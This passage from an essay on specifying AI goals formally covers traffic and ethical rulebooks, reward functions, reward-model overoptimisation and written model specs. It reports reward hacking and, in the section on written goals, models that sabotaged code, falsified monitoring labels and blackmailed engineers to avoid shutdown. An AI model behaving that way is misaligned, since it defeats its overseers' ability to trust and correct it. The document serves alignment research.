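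All vehicles satisfied the rules against stopping and against reversing or turning round, as well as the rule on leaving a lane free for emergency vehicles. They did so vacuously, because none of these situations came up in the recordings. At intersections, about 90% of vehicles satisfied the stop-sign rule, but most never passed a stop sign. So at least a fifth of those that did pass one broke the rule, mostly by rolling slowly over the line.

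The intersection rules also leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and signals from police officers, and they assume that the car has a clear view. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff attribute some of these gaps to lack of space in the paper, but a car that obeyed only these rules could not safely drive through a town.

Westhofen and colleagues, working with a carmaker and a law firm, tried to formalise every rule in the German code that applies to motorways. They found more than 160 and formalised 111. Most of the rest only define terms. The work required over 600 terms, and 62% of the formalised rules were complete. The others depended on fewer than 60 terms that the team could not fully define, about half of them because the law itself is vague. One is "to endanger", which the intersection rules replaced with numbers. Another is "generally", as in the rule that a driver must *generally*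 leave enough room to stop behind the vehicle in front. That rule has exceptions, such as for convoys, and nobody can list them all. Queensland's overtaking rules have the same problem. A paper on them in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, eds., 2022) picks out "can safely overtake" and "clear view" as phrases that an automated car can hardly follow.

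Westhofen and colleagues wrote two versions of each vague rule. A car that satisfies the strict version has certainly obeyed the law, and one that violates the lenient version has certainly broken it. Cases in between remain undecided. Under the distance rule, a car in a convoy or just pulling away from a standstill would not count as a certain violator. This approach suits verification, since a designer can require the strict version and accept some needless caution. It would also suit learned classifiers, with "emergency" covering everything the network cannot confidently rule out. On the grid, however, the strict versions of two rules may conflict, as when two districts both have emergencies and there is only enough power for one.

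### Rules that conflict

If two rules conflict, no policy satisfies both, so verification always fails. One remedy is to write each exception into the rule's condition, as *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) does, but the list of exceptions can grow very long. The other is to rank the rules and let a system break a lower-ranked rule to keep a higher-ranked one.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) takes this approach for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule in a *rulebook* is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. A rule against speeding might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a rule against hurting people might measure the kinetic energy that a crash transfers to human bodies. The car prefers outcome A to outcome B if, for every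 rule on which A does worse, A does better on a more important rule. It will therefore cross a solid line to avoid a collision. The designers may leave some rules unranked, and the car is then free to choose. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of the field, describes later methods that also relax the less important rules first.

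Strictly ranking rules can prevent worthwhile trade-offs. In one example from Censi and colleagues, the rule against collisions for which the car is at fault ranks above the rule against collisions that others cause. The car therefore hits an obstacle in its own lane rather than swerve into oncoming traffic, which seems right. But the ranking also means that no reduction in harm from collisions others cause, however large, can justify the slightest increase in harm from collisions for which the car is at fault. Censi and colleagues would like national regulations, based on public debate, to set the priorities.

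### Ethical rules as checkable invariants

Some researchers apply the same methods to ethics. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose training AI systems from the start with ethical rules that a program can check. They review two related projects. Priya and Rao (2025) used a logic of obligation and time to check the fairness of loan predictions and of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will reoffend. Ghosh and Smith (2026) classified a drone's possible actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and checked its behaviour against temporal formulas.

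Drechsler and Plump's rules are invariants, conditions that must hold at every moment, such as "never endanger human life" and "never deliberately lie". Each has a priority: 100 for protecting life, 90 for avoiding serious harm, 50 for truthfulness, 40 for privacy. To choose between two actions, their program compares the number of violations at each priority, starting with the highest, and picks the action with fewer at the first difference. If an attacker asks where someone is, only the truthful answer endangers a life, so the program picks the lie without needing a special exception for attackers. Some rules, such as the one against discrimination, are strict, and the program rejects an action that breaks a strict rule if an alternative breaks none. If two actions tie at every priority, the program reports that the rules do not settle the choice, and a person can decide.

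Each rule is either broken or not, so the program doesn't account for how badly a plan breaks it. Suppose one switching plan would endanger a single patient and reveal a customer's medical details, and another would endanger a whole city and reveal nothing. Both break the rules on life and serious harm, so the program compares them on privacy and selects the plan that endangers the city. Violation measures like those in the rulebooks would avoid this mistake, though someone would have to define them.

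Drechsler and Plump are clear about the larger limit. Their program receives a list of true-or-false facts about each action, such as whether it manipulates anyone, and does not examine the action itself. If something upstream classifies misleading emotional pressure as ordinary advice, the program will approve it, and its reasoning will contain no error. They also give a temporal rule that would suit the grid controller, which in LTL reads

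G (dangerous_action → authorised)

Checking this takes little more than a record of what the operators have authorised. The hard part is deciding which of the controller's switching orders are dangerous, since the formula does not restrict a dangerous order that has not been labelled as one.

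## Reward functions, reward models and written principles

A temporal logic formula divides possible futures into those that satisfy it and those that do not. Developers who train AI systems by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, usually state the goal as a reward function instead. The function may be a line of code or a neural network that has learned to predict which behaviour people prefer. For today's general-purpose models, developers also write the goal in ordinary language.

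### What a reward function can express

The standard kind is a *Markov reward*, R(s, a, s′), which depends only on the latest step: the state s, the action a and the next state s′. Each policy π then has a score,

J(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …]

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. On the grid, R might be minus the number of customers without power during the last minute.

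The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. If he is right, some reward function captures "benefit humanity", and the only difficulty is finding it. But *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that no Markov reward function can express some very simple goals.

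In a power-grid version of their example, a substation has two transformers, A and B, and the controller picks one for the day and one for the night. To share the wear, the operators want it to use each transformer once, in either order. Let a and b be the rewards for using A and B by day, and c and d the rewards for using them by night.

| Day | Night | Do the operators want this? | Reward for 24 hours |
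| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | Yes | a + d |
| B | A | Yes | b + c |
| A | A | No | a + c |
| B | B | No | b + d |

The scores of the two wanted plans add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the scores of the two unwanted plans, so no choice of numbers can make both wanted plans score higher than both unwanted ones. Discounting doesn't help, because it multiplies c and d by the same factor in every row.

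The designer can solve this problem by including in the night state which transformer ran by day, then giving a reward of 1 for using the other one. Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that takes a goal and an environment and returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. They ran it on random goals in small random environments, and in almost every setting they tried, some goals had no reward function. The algorithm needs an exact description of the environment. Even when a goal has a reward function in each of two environments, there may be no single function that works in both, so a designer whose world model changes may have to change the reward even though the goal is the same.

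Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, looked at three kinds of goal that people often have. They count a reward function as expressing a goal only if it ranks all policies correctly, bad ones included, because training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy. (If only the best policy mattered, any fixed rule for choosing actions would have a reward function, namely one that pays the system for following the rule.)

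- *Several goals at once.* Suppose a controller can supply the north every evening, supply the south every evening, or toss a coin each time. The operators care most about the worse-off region, so they prefer the coin. A reward function that adds up the two regions' supply, with any weights, puts the coin exactly halfway between the other plans, so it can't come first. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can combine several reward functions only as a weighted sum, much as in Harsanyi's theorem. A strict order of priority, like that in a rulebook, has no Markov reward except in degenerate cases.
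- *Caution about risk.* Most people would take 5 for certain over an even chance of 11 or nothing, though the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. In economics, a curved utility function such as a square root represents this. Skalse and Abate prove that when γ is at least 0.5, no second reward function can apply such a curve to the total of the first. The only changes that keep the order of all conceivable histories are a shift and a change of scale.
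- *What the system could do.* "The operators must always be able to take back control" does not require them ever to do it. For any one environment, a designer can list the states from which they could, and penalise all the others, but no reward function expresses the goal in every environment. Linear temporal logic has the same gap, because its formulas describe only what in fact happens.

Skalse and Abate point out that algorithms exist for many of these goals if the designer gives up the single Markov reward. Which replacement to choose is less clear. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating a goal and argue that none is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. Linear temporal logic can express goals that *reward machines* cannot, for example,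 and the reverse is also true. (A reward machine is a reward function with a small memory, like the automata that verifiers build from formulas.)

### When the reward hypothesis holds

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to be true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between lotteries over histories. The preferences have to satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, which concerns time. Take two possible futures and put the same extra step t in front of both. By the fifth axiom, this may weaken the preference between them, by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but may not reverse it. Preferences that meet all five axioms have a utility function that builds up one step at a time,

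u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where h is the rest of the history and r is a Markov reward. The converse also holds, so any goal with such a reward meets the axioms.

The transformer goal breaks the fifth axiom. After a day on A the operators prefer B for the night, and after a day on B they prefer A, so the day's step can reverse the preference. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the first four axioms are enough, because the designer can set each reward equal to the rise in utility from that step. The system would then have to store its entire history.

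Adding memory doesn't help with goals that break any of the first four axioms, such as limits on risk. Suppose the operators want the cheapest plan whose chance of a blackout is at most 1%. Plan A costs £1 million with a risk of 1.5%, plan B costs £2 million with a risk of 0.5%, and plan C costs £3 million with no risk. They choose B over A, because A is over the limit. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides between their chosen plan and C. Choosing A then gives an overall risk of 0.75% and an average cost of £2 million, while choosing B gives an average cost of £2.5 million, so they now prefer A. This violates independence, which requires them to prefer B in both cases, and Bowling and colleagues show that limits of this kind can violate continuity too. A guarantee such as "the risk of a blackout stays below one in ten thousand" therefore can't, in general, be rewritten as a reward function.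 *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that accepting the reward hypothesis means denying that some goals are incomparable, so the gaps in people's preferences are again a problem.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Nobody can write R by hand for "give a helpful answer", so developers learn it from people. Raters see two answers to the same question, or two plans for the same evening, and pick the better one. A neural network gives each option y a score r(y), and the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians introduced in 1952, turns two scores into a prediction:

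Pr(a rater prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))/β))

The number β represents how noisy the raters are. With β = 1, an option that scores one point more than its rival should win 73% of the time, and one that scores three points more should win 95% of the time. For each comparison, the training program calculates a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the rater's choice. If the network gave an option a 73% chance of winning, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose that option and 1.31 if the rater chose the other. The program adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would leave the probabilities and penalties unchanged.

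The trained reward model is a definite function, so a designer could use it in a specification. Suppose a verifier proved that every plan from the grid controller scores at least one point higher than the plan the operators would have written. As with a learned label for "emergency", the proof would concern only the network's output, here its prediction that raters would prefer the controller's plan at least 73% of the time. That prediction could be wrong, because the network learned from plans that people had seen and the controller may produce very different ones. Even if the prediction were right, the proof would cover only which plan raters pick when they compare two side by side, and they can make mistakes in that comparison.

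### Why behaviour does not fix the reward

Fitting a reward to people's choices requires some assumption about how their choices relate to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much depends on it. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and so contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R). Suppose an operator always cuts off the steelworks in a shortage and spares the hospital. At least three explanations fit everything she does:

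| What she values | How she chooses |
| --- | --- |
| Whatever she in fact does, so sparing the hospital | She always picks the best action |
| The exact opposite | She always picks the worst action by her own standards |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed habit |

An AI that served the first set of values would protect the hospital, and one that served the second would cut it off. More observation can't show which values she holds, because the theorem assumes that the observer already knows exactly what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, without any assumption about the planner, every policy the AI could adopt risks a shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible.

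When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by program length, as PreDCA does, and show that this rule doesn't help. In any explanation that fits, applying the planner to the reward produces the operator's behaviour, and a few more lines of code can turn that behaviour into any of the three explanations in the table. So all three are at most a few lines longer than the simplest explanation that fits. Reversing the signs also adds only a few symbols, because if (p, R) fits, so does the pair with reward −R and a planner that minimises wherever p maximises.

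The sensible explanation, in which she wants roughly what we think she wants and sometimes errs, is probably longer because it has to include the size of each of her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about length as a conjecture. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

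They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which observation cannot supply. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's motives. The robot in the cooperative game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues needs one too. The Bradley–Terry formula and the off-switch game both assume that people err less often when more is at stake. This assumption rules out the operator who always picks the worst action, but the formula treats errors as random, and many human errors are not. If raters regularly prefer confident answers to correct ones, the formula counts that preference as evidence that they want confidence.

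### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

One systematic distortion arises because people judge behaviour partly by where it is likely to lead. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like the taste, or may dislike it and want to be healthy. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) model raters who judge short pieces of behaviour with this kind of foresight. They prove that if such raters compare single steps, the usual fitting method returns a reward model that scores each state by its future prospects, and so rewards useful means as if they were ends.

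Their example of the damage has three states, which could describe a power grid. On an ordinary day the reward is 0, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the controller can start works on a new power line. Each day of works is a nuisance, with a reward of −1. If the controller finishes the works, the new line comes into service the next day, with a reward of 100, and then ordinary days resume. The controller can also keep the works going. If it always finishes them after one day, a cycle takes 102 days on average and earns a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 a day.

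Suppose the raters know that works lead to new lines, and the reward model gives each day of works +1, a hundredth of the reward for a new line, instead of −1. Finishing the works then earns 101 every 102 days, or 0.99 a day, while never finishing earns 1 a day. The best policy under the reward model is to dig up the road forever, and no policy could do worse by the operators' own standards.

This happens because the end is valuable but rarely available, and the means is easy to stay in. Marklund and colleagues prove the result only for these three states, but expect similar failures wherever both conditions hold. An ordinary test of the reward model might well miss the problem, because the model ranks a finished line far above works, and works above an ordinary day, just as a rater who considered the future would.

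### Goodhart's law and hackable rewards

These are cases of *Goodhart's law*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) proves part of it as a theorem. The paper calls a proxy *unhackable* if switching to a policy with a higher expected proxy score never lowers the expected true score. If the system may choose among all policies, including ones that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward is constant.

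A policy's expected score is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing. Suppose the true reward counts each minute of supply in the north and south equally, while the proxy gives the north a weight of 1 and the south a weight of 0.99. A controller that adds 995 minutes in the north by taking 1,000 from the south raises the proxy by 5 and lowers the true reward by 5. Whenever the two sets of weights differ, some exchange like this is possible.

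The theorem applies to all imperfect proxies, good and terrible alike. In the example, the true reward falls by 5 minutes out of thousands, which nobody would notice. The result also assumes that the system has all policies available. Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable proxies always exist when the system has only a finite set of policies to choose from. But the theorem does mean that a designer seeking a guarantee cannot prove that a system got better by proving that its proxy score went up.

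*Correlated Proxies* (2024) suggests a looser definition that separates serious cases from trivial ones. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward tend to rise and fall together. A system hacks the proxy if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. By this standard, the controller that moved 1,000 minutes of supply has hacked the proxy only if its customers end up worse off than under the operators.

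### Measuring over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of how soon optimising a reward model starts to do harm. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 100,000 comparisons that the larger model had labelled. They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

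They measured optimisation pressure by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model's answers before and after. With d as the square root of this divergence, the true score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and how much data it learned from (this β is not the raters' noise). Setting the slope to zero shows where the true score peaks:

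| Method | True score peaks at | Height of the peak | All gains gone at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-n | d = α / 2β | α² / 4β | Twice that distance |
| Reinforcement learning | d = e^(α/β − 1) | β · e^(α/β − 1) | About 2.7 times that distance |

If, for example, α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true score under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which means picking from about 1,400 answers. Picking from about 200 billion answers would bring the true score back to where it started, while the proxy's score kept rising. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the result at n = 60,000.

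Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak true score, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model did not over-optimise faster. A penalty on divergence, which developers often add to prevent over-optimisation, had the same effect on the true score as stopping early.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. If that noise had the same variance as the true score, the true score would rise on average by half as much as the proxy, and would keep rising as optimisation continued. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall had another cause, or that the errors were distributed differently.

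They could not find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, offer one. With M comparisons and a divergence of K, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min{ln M, K})

They derive this from a simple model in which every answer's true reward is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can at most identify the best of 2M draws, which improves very slowly as M grows. Even if every comparison is relevant to the question at hand, the gain can't exceed 3.9σ with a thousand comparisons or 5.4σ with a million. A designer should therefore let K grow only as fast as ln M, because the reward model has no information to guide optimisation beyond that point.

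The experiments support the rule fairly well. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for human raters, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true reward that each could deliver. The formula accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation. When they added noise that changed about a third of the labels, ln M fitted the smallest proxy's results as well as the square root of ln M did. The rule still needs a test with human raters. It also needs one with reinforcement learning, because the experiments only selected or reweighted answers that an existing model had already written.

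The part of their proof that concerns K also holds with the signs reversed, so within their model, a system whose divergence from its starting point is at most K cannot do worse than that starting point by more than σ√(2K) on average. A limit on K can be stated formally without describing human values, and it caps the harm a bad reward model can do. It also caps the benefit of a good one, and it gives little reassurance if the system the developers started from was already harmful.

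### Goals written in words

The companies that build the most advanced models now state their goals mainly in prose. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. OpenAI has its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation. Instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what people want, but the model has to use judgement in situations they don't cover. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style.

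In Gabriel's terms, the goal under the new text is to satisfy intentions, and instructions are evidence of them. This is the closest thing in current use to "do what the overseers intend".

Developers have several ways of getting such a text into a model. Anthropic described one in its 2022 paper *Constitutional AI*:

1. The model answers a question, criticises its answer in the light of one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developers then train it on the rewritten answers.
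2. The model reads pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle.
3. These choices take the place of human comparisons in fitting a reward model, and the developers optimise against it as usual.

OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes a method for teaching a written safety specification to models that reason before they answer. The model first trains on examples whose reasoning refers to the relevant passages of the specification. A second model, which is given the specification, then grades further answers. Anthropic has also trained models on documents that discuss its constitution.

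In the first two methods, the written principles are reduced to a score from a neural network, which the system learns to increase. The measurements of over-optimisation should apply to that score whether it is based on human judgements or written principles. Written principles are still easier than a large set of comparisons for people to read, debate and revise.

The text is "formal" only in the sense of being official. A specification ψ has to return a number, and English text does not return one until a reader interprets it. A designer could make the text precise by choosing a reader, for instance by defining ψ as the probability that a particular language model outputs "this complies" when given the text and a record of the system's behaviour. But a different language model would give a different specification from the same text.

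Language models can interpret the same written principles differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote a large number of requests in which two legitimate principles conflict, and gave them to twelve leading models. The models' responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. Wide disagreement was a strong sign of a fault in the written principles, such as a direct contradiction or a passage open to several interpretations. This is an easy way to find passages that need work, but it would miss any that all the models misread in the same way, which is quite possible because they learn from much the same writing.

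Training a model on a text also does not guarantee that the model will follow it in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic has published four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. In earlier tests with fictional dilemmas, models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

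*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used those dilemmas to study which kinds of training carry over, in experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to give people good advice about their ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one such test to about zero, although advising someone is a very different task from facing the choice oneself. Documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on it but not its results in separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test would have wrongly concluded that the model had learned the principle.

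## Checking that a formal statement says what was meant

Whichever formalism a designer chooses, someone has to check that the statement matches what people meant. Software engineers have the most experience with this problem, but the goals they specify are much simpler than "do what the overseers intend", and they can often find out afterwards whether a specification was wrong and why.

### Bugs in verified software

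*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems that came with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system is a group of computers that keep copies of the same data, so that the service survives if one fails. A national grid controller would probably run on one. The researchers found the bugs by reading the code and testing it with lost network packets, sudden crashes and similar faults.

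| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The protocols, which had proofs | 0 | |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in a client program that could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool that reported success when the prover had crashed |
| Unproved code between the protocols and the network or disk | 11 | Code that expected every request to arrive in one piece |

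The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols and found none, whereas a year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. This comparison is rough because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users.

Most of the 16 bugs came from false assumptions about the network, the disk or the computer's memory. In the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, these would be errors in the world model. In one case, a function that a tool generated from proved code ran out of memory because the proof did not cover memory use. *who watches the watchers* describes a more recent example, in which random testing of a verified version of the compression library zlib revealed a memory error in the runtime software of the proof language Lean. Apple combines proofs of its cryptographic code with conventional testing, simulation and independent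 review.

One of the specification bugs shows how easily experts can misread each other. Networks sometimes deliver a message such as "raise output by 50 megawatts" twice, and the system should act on it only once. IronFleet's program did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program so that it acted on duplicates, and the verifier still accepted it. When they reported this, IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew. The developers had proved "linearizability", which as they understood the term did not include acting only once, and they added a comment to the code explaining this.

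### Proofs become cheap

Until recently, proofs took so much work that only a few important programs were verified. CompCert, a verified compiler from 2005, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann expected AI to change this, because a language model's mistakes do no harm if a proof checker rejects every invalid proof and makes the model try again. Within a year, Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that this took 11 days of largely autonomous work, 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

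Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line: no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Mathematicians agree on what this means, so the length of the proof doesn't make it harder to check that a formal statement of the theorem captures what was meant. Most software has no short statement of what it should do that everyone interprets the same way. In October 2026, Anthropic and the start-up Theorem announced a project that dealt with this by choosing a property that is easy to state for any program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

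The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data to a library to see whether it breaks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that each of 239 such tests exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. (An assertion is a condition in the code that stops the program if it is false.) Random testing can check only a sample of these inputs.

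The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers only the parts of each library that the 239 tests exercise.
- It does not cover larger inputs.
- It holds for a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a type of processor.

The last limit matters because most servers and PCs use x86 processors, which run different compiled code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a whole x86 program running on Linux, which Leip's team believes is the first of its kind. Leip notes that working with compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler.

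"Does not crash" means the same thing for every program, so Claude could prove it without anyone writing down what each library is for. But the property is weak, since a compression library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy it unless the test contained an assertion about the output. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with errors like this, where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These errors rarely cause a failure that automated tools detect. To prove that a program has none, someone would first have to write those rules down.

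Practitioners report that getting the formal statement right is now harder than proving it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in saying so, but engineers at Succinct, a cryptography company, report in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that writing the definitions and assumptions everyone has to trust was harder than writing the proofs.

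### Letting a model write the specification

If AI can write proofs, it might also be able to write specifications. CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming tasks, tests this in four steps. A model writes a formal specification in Lean from an English description, then proves it equivalent to a reference specification that a person wrote. Next, the model writes the program and proves that the program meets the reference specification. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed all four steps on one task.

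*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with three newer AI agents, which could run Lean and correct their own work. It also counted how many specifications were "arguably valid", meaning they matched a defensible reading of the English even if they differed from the reference.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification arguably valid | 98.8% | 93.2% | 87.0% |
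| Specification proved equivalent to the reference | 41.6% | 37.3% | 28.6% |
| Program proved correct against the agent's own valid specification | 96.2% | 90.4% | 75.2% |

The last row leaves out four tasks with defects that no specification could get round. Two of them depended on unsolved problems in mathematics.

The large gap between the first two rows is mainly the fault of the references. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the 161, and the people who had created CLEVER accepted every one of these findings. In 21 references, the writer had misinterpreted the English. Most of the other errors were slips in writing the Lean, and the commonest slip, in 15 references, was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". On the grid, "every emergency gets a response" would become

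G (emergency ∧ response)

which requires there to be an emergency at every moment. In 12 references, Lean grouped the parts of a formula differently from what the writer had intended.

Another 13 references were sound, but the English could be read another way, and none of the agents' specifications matched them. Many of these differences concerned inputs at the edge of what the task covered. For the 105 tasks where Claude's second attempt did not match the reference, the researchers asked it to list every reading the English allowed. Only 15 of the 290 specifications it wrote matched the references.

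A proof that two specifications are equivalent can also be worthless. CLEVER's theorem states that a program meets one specification exactly when it meets the other, so if no program can meet either, the theorem is true even if the two are unrelated. Two of Claude's successful proofs were of this kind.

The 98.8% figure also needs some caution. The CLEVER team confirmed the errors in the references, but the verdicts on Claude's specifications came from Claude, and Sosso and colleagues then inspected them for errors. The tasks are also single functions with a clear purpose, which makes them very different from a goal such as "keep the power on, as the operators intend".

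On 34 tasks, Claude proved a program correct against a reference that the audit had found flawed. This weakens one of the main protections of verified software. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a verified component normally fails only if the program has a bug and a matching gap in the specification or the verifier leaves it undetected. The two errors are unlikely to match when different people write the program and the specification, but if one model writes both, a single misreading of the English can cause both errors.

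### Proofs that establish very little

Even a valid proof may concern almost nothing, and Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that people mean many different things by "formally verified". Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three questions that a single success rate hides:

1. Does the verifier accept the proof?
2. Does the proved statement refer to the specification at all?
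3. Does the specification capture what the user wanted?

They first reproduced an existing method in which a model writes a program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and a tool then translates it into Python. Dafny programmers use an "ensures" clause to state what a piece of code must achieve. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for a standard set of programming tasks. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no ensures clause, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in the specification. On two other sets of tasks, 2.7% and 2.3% had an ensures clause that did so.

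Vempaty and colleagues warn against reading these figures as the share of meaningful proofs, because a clause can state something useful without referring to a separate definition. Claude was also following a prompt whose worked example contained no ensures clause, so the low figures probably reflect the prompt more than Claude's ability, although the experiment did not separate the two. CLEVER asked for a specification every time, and Claude nearly always wrote a reasonable one.

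A program can pass verification and still be wrong if its specification is too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification accepts any number that is not negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes verification. Their system rejects any program whose proof does not refer to the specification. On two sets of tasks in the language Rust, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests, though some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from errors in the tests.

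Passing the tests did not show that the specification was right either. Of 1,316 programs that had a proof and had passed all their tests, only 535 passed a benchmark's full set of checks. These include turning the specification into a program and seeing whether it accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones. Many of the others were probably good programs with poor specifications, which a later, buggy version could also satisfy.

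### How to test a statement

The most obvious method is to read the statement carefully. Succinct's engineers put each English theorem next to its Lean version and found that this made the review much easier. *Updates* (2026) describes a registry that keeps theorem statements separate from their proofs, so that human experts can approve the statements and ignore thousands of lines that the computer has checked. But CLEVER's references contained errors that their writers missed. Reading works best when the statement is short and the reader did not write it.

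A second method is to *try the statement on examples*, including wrong ones. A specification for finding the largest number should accept 7 for the list 5, 3, 7 and reject 0. Fonseca and colleagues also tested specifications with a tool that disabled pieces of IronFleet's code at random and looked for versions that still passed verification, since any such version does something the specification should forbid but doesn't. The tool needed an average of 18 attempts to remove the protection against duplicates from one function and about 8,000 from another. The developer has to tell the tool which functions to target.

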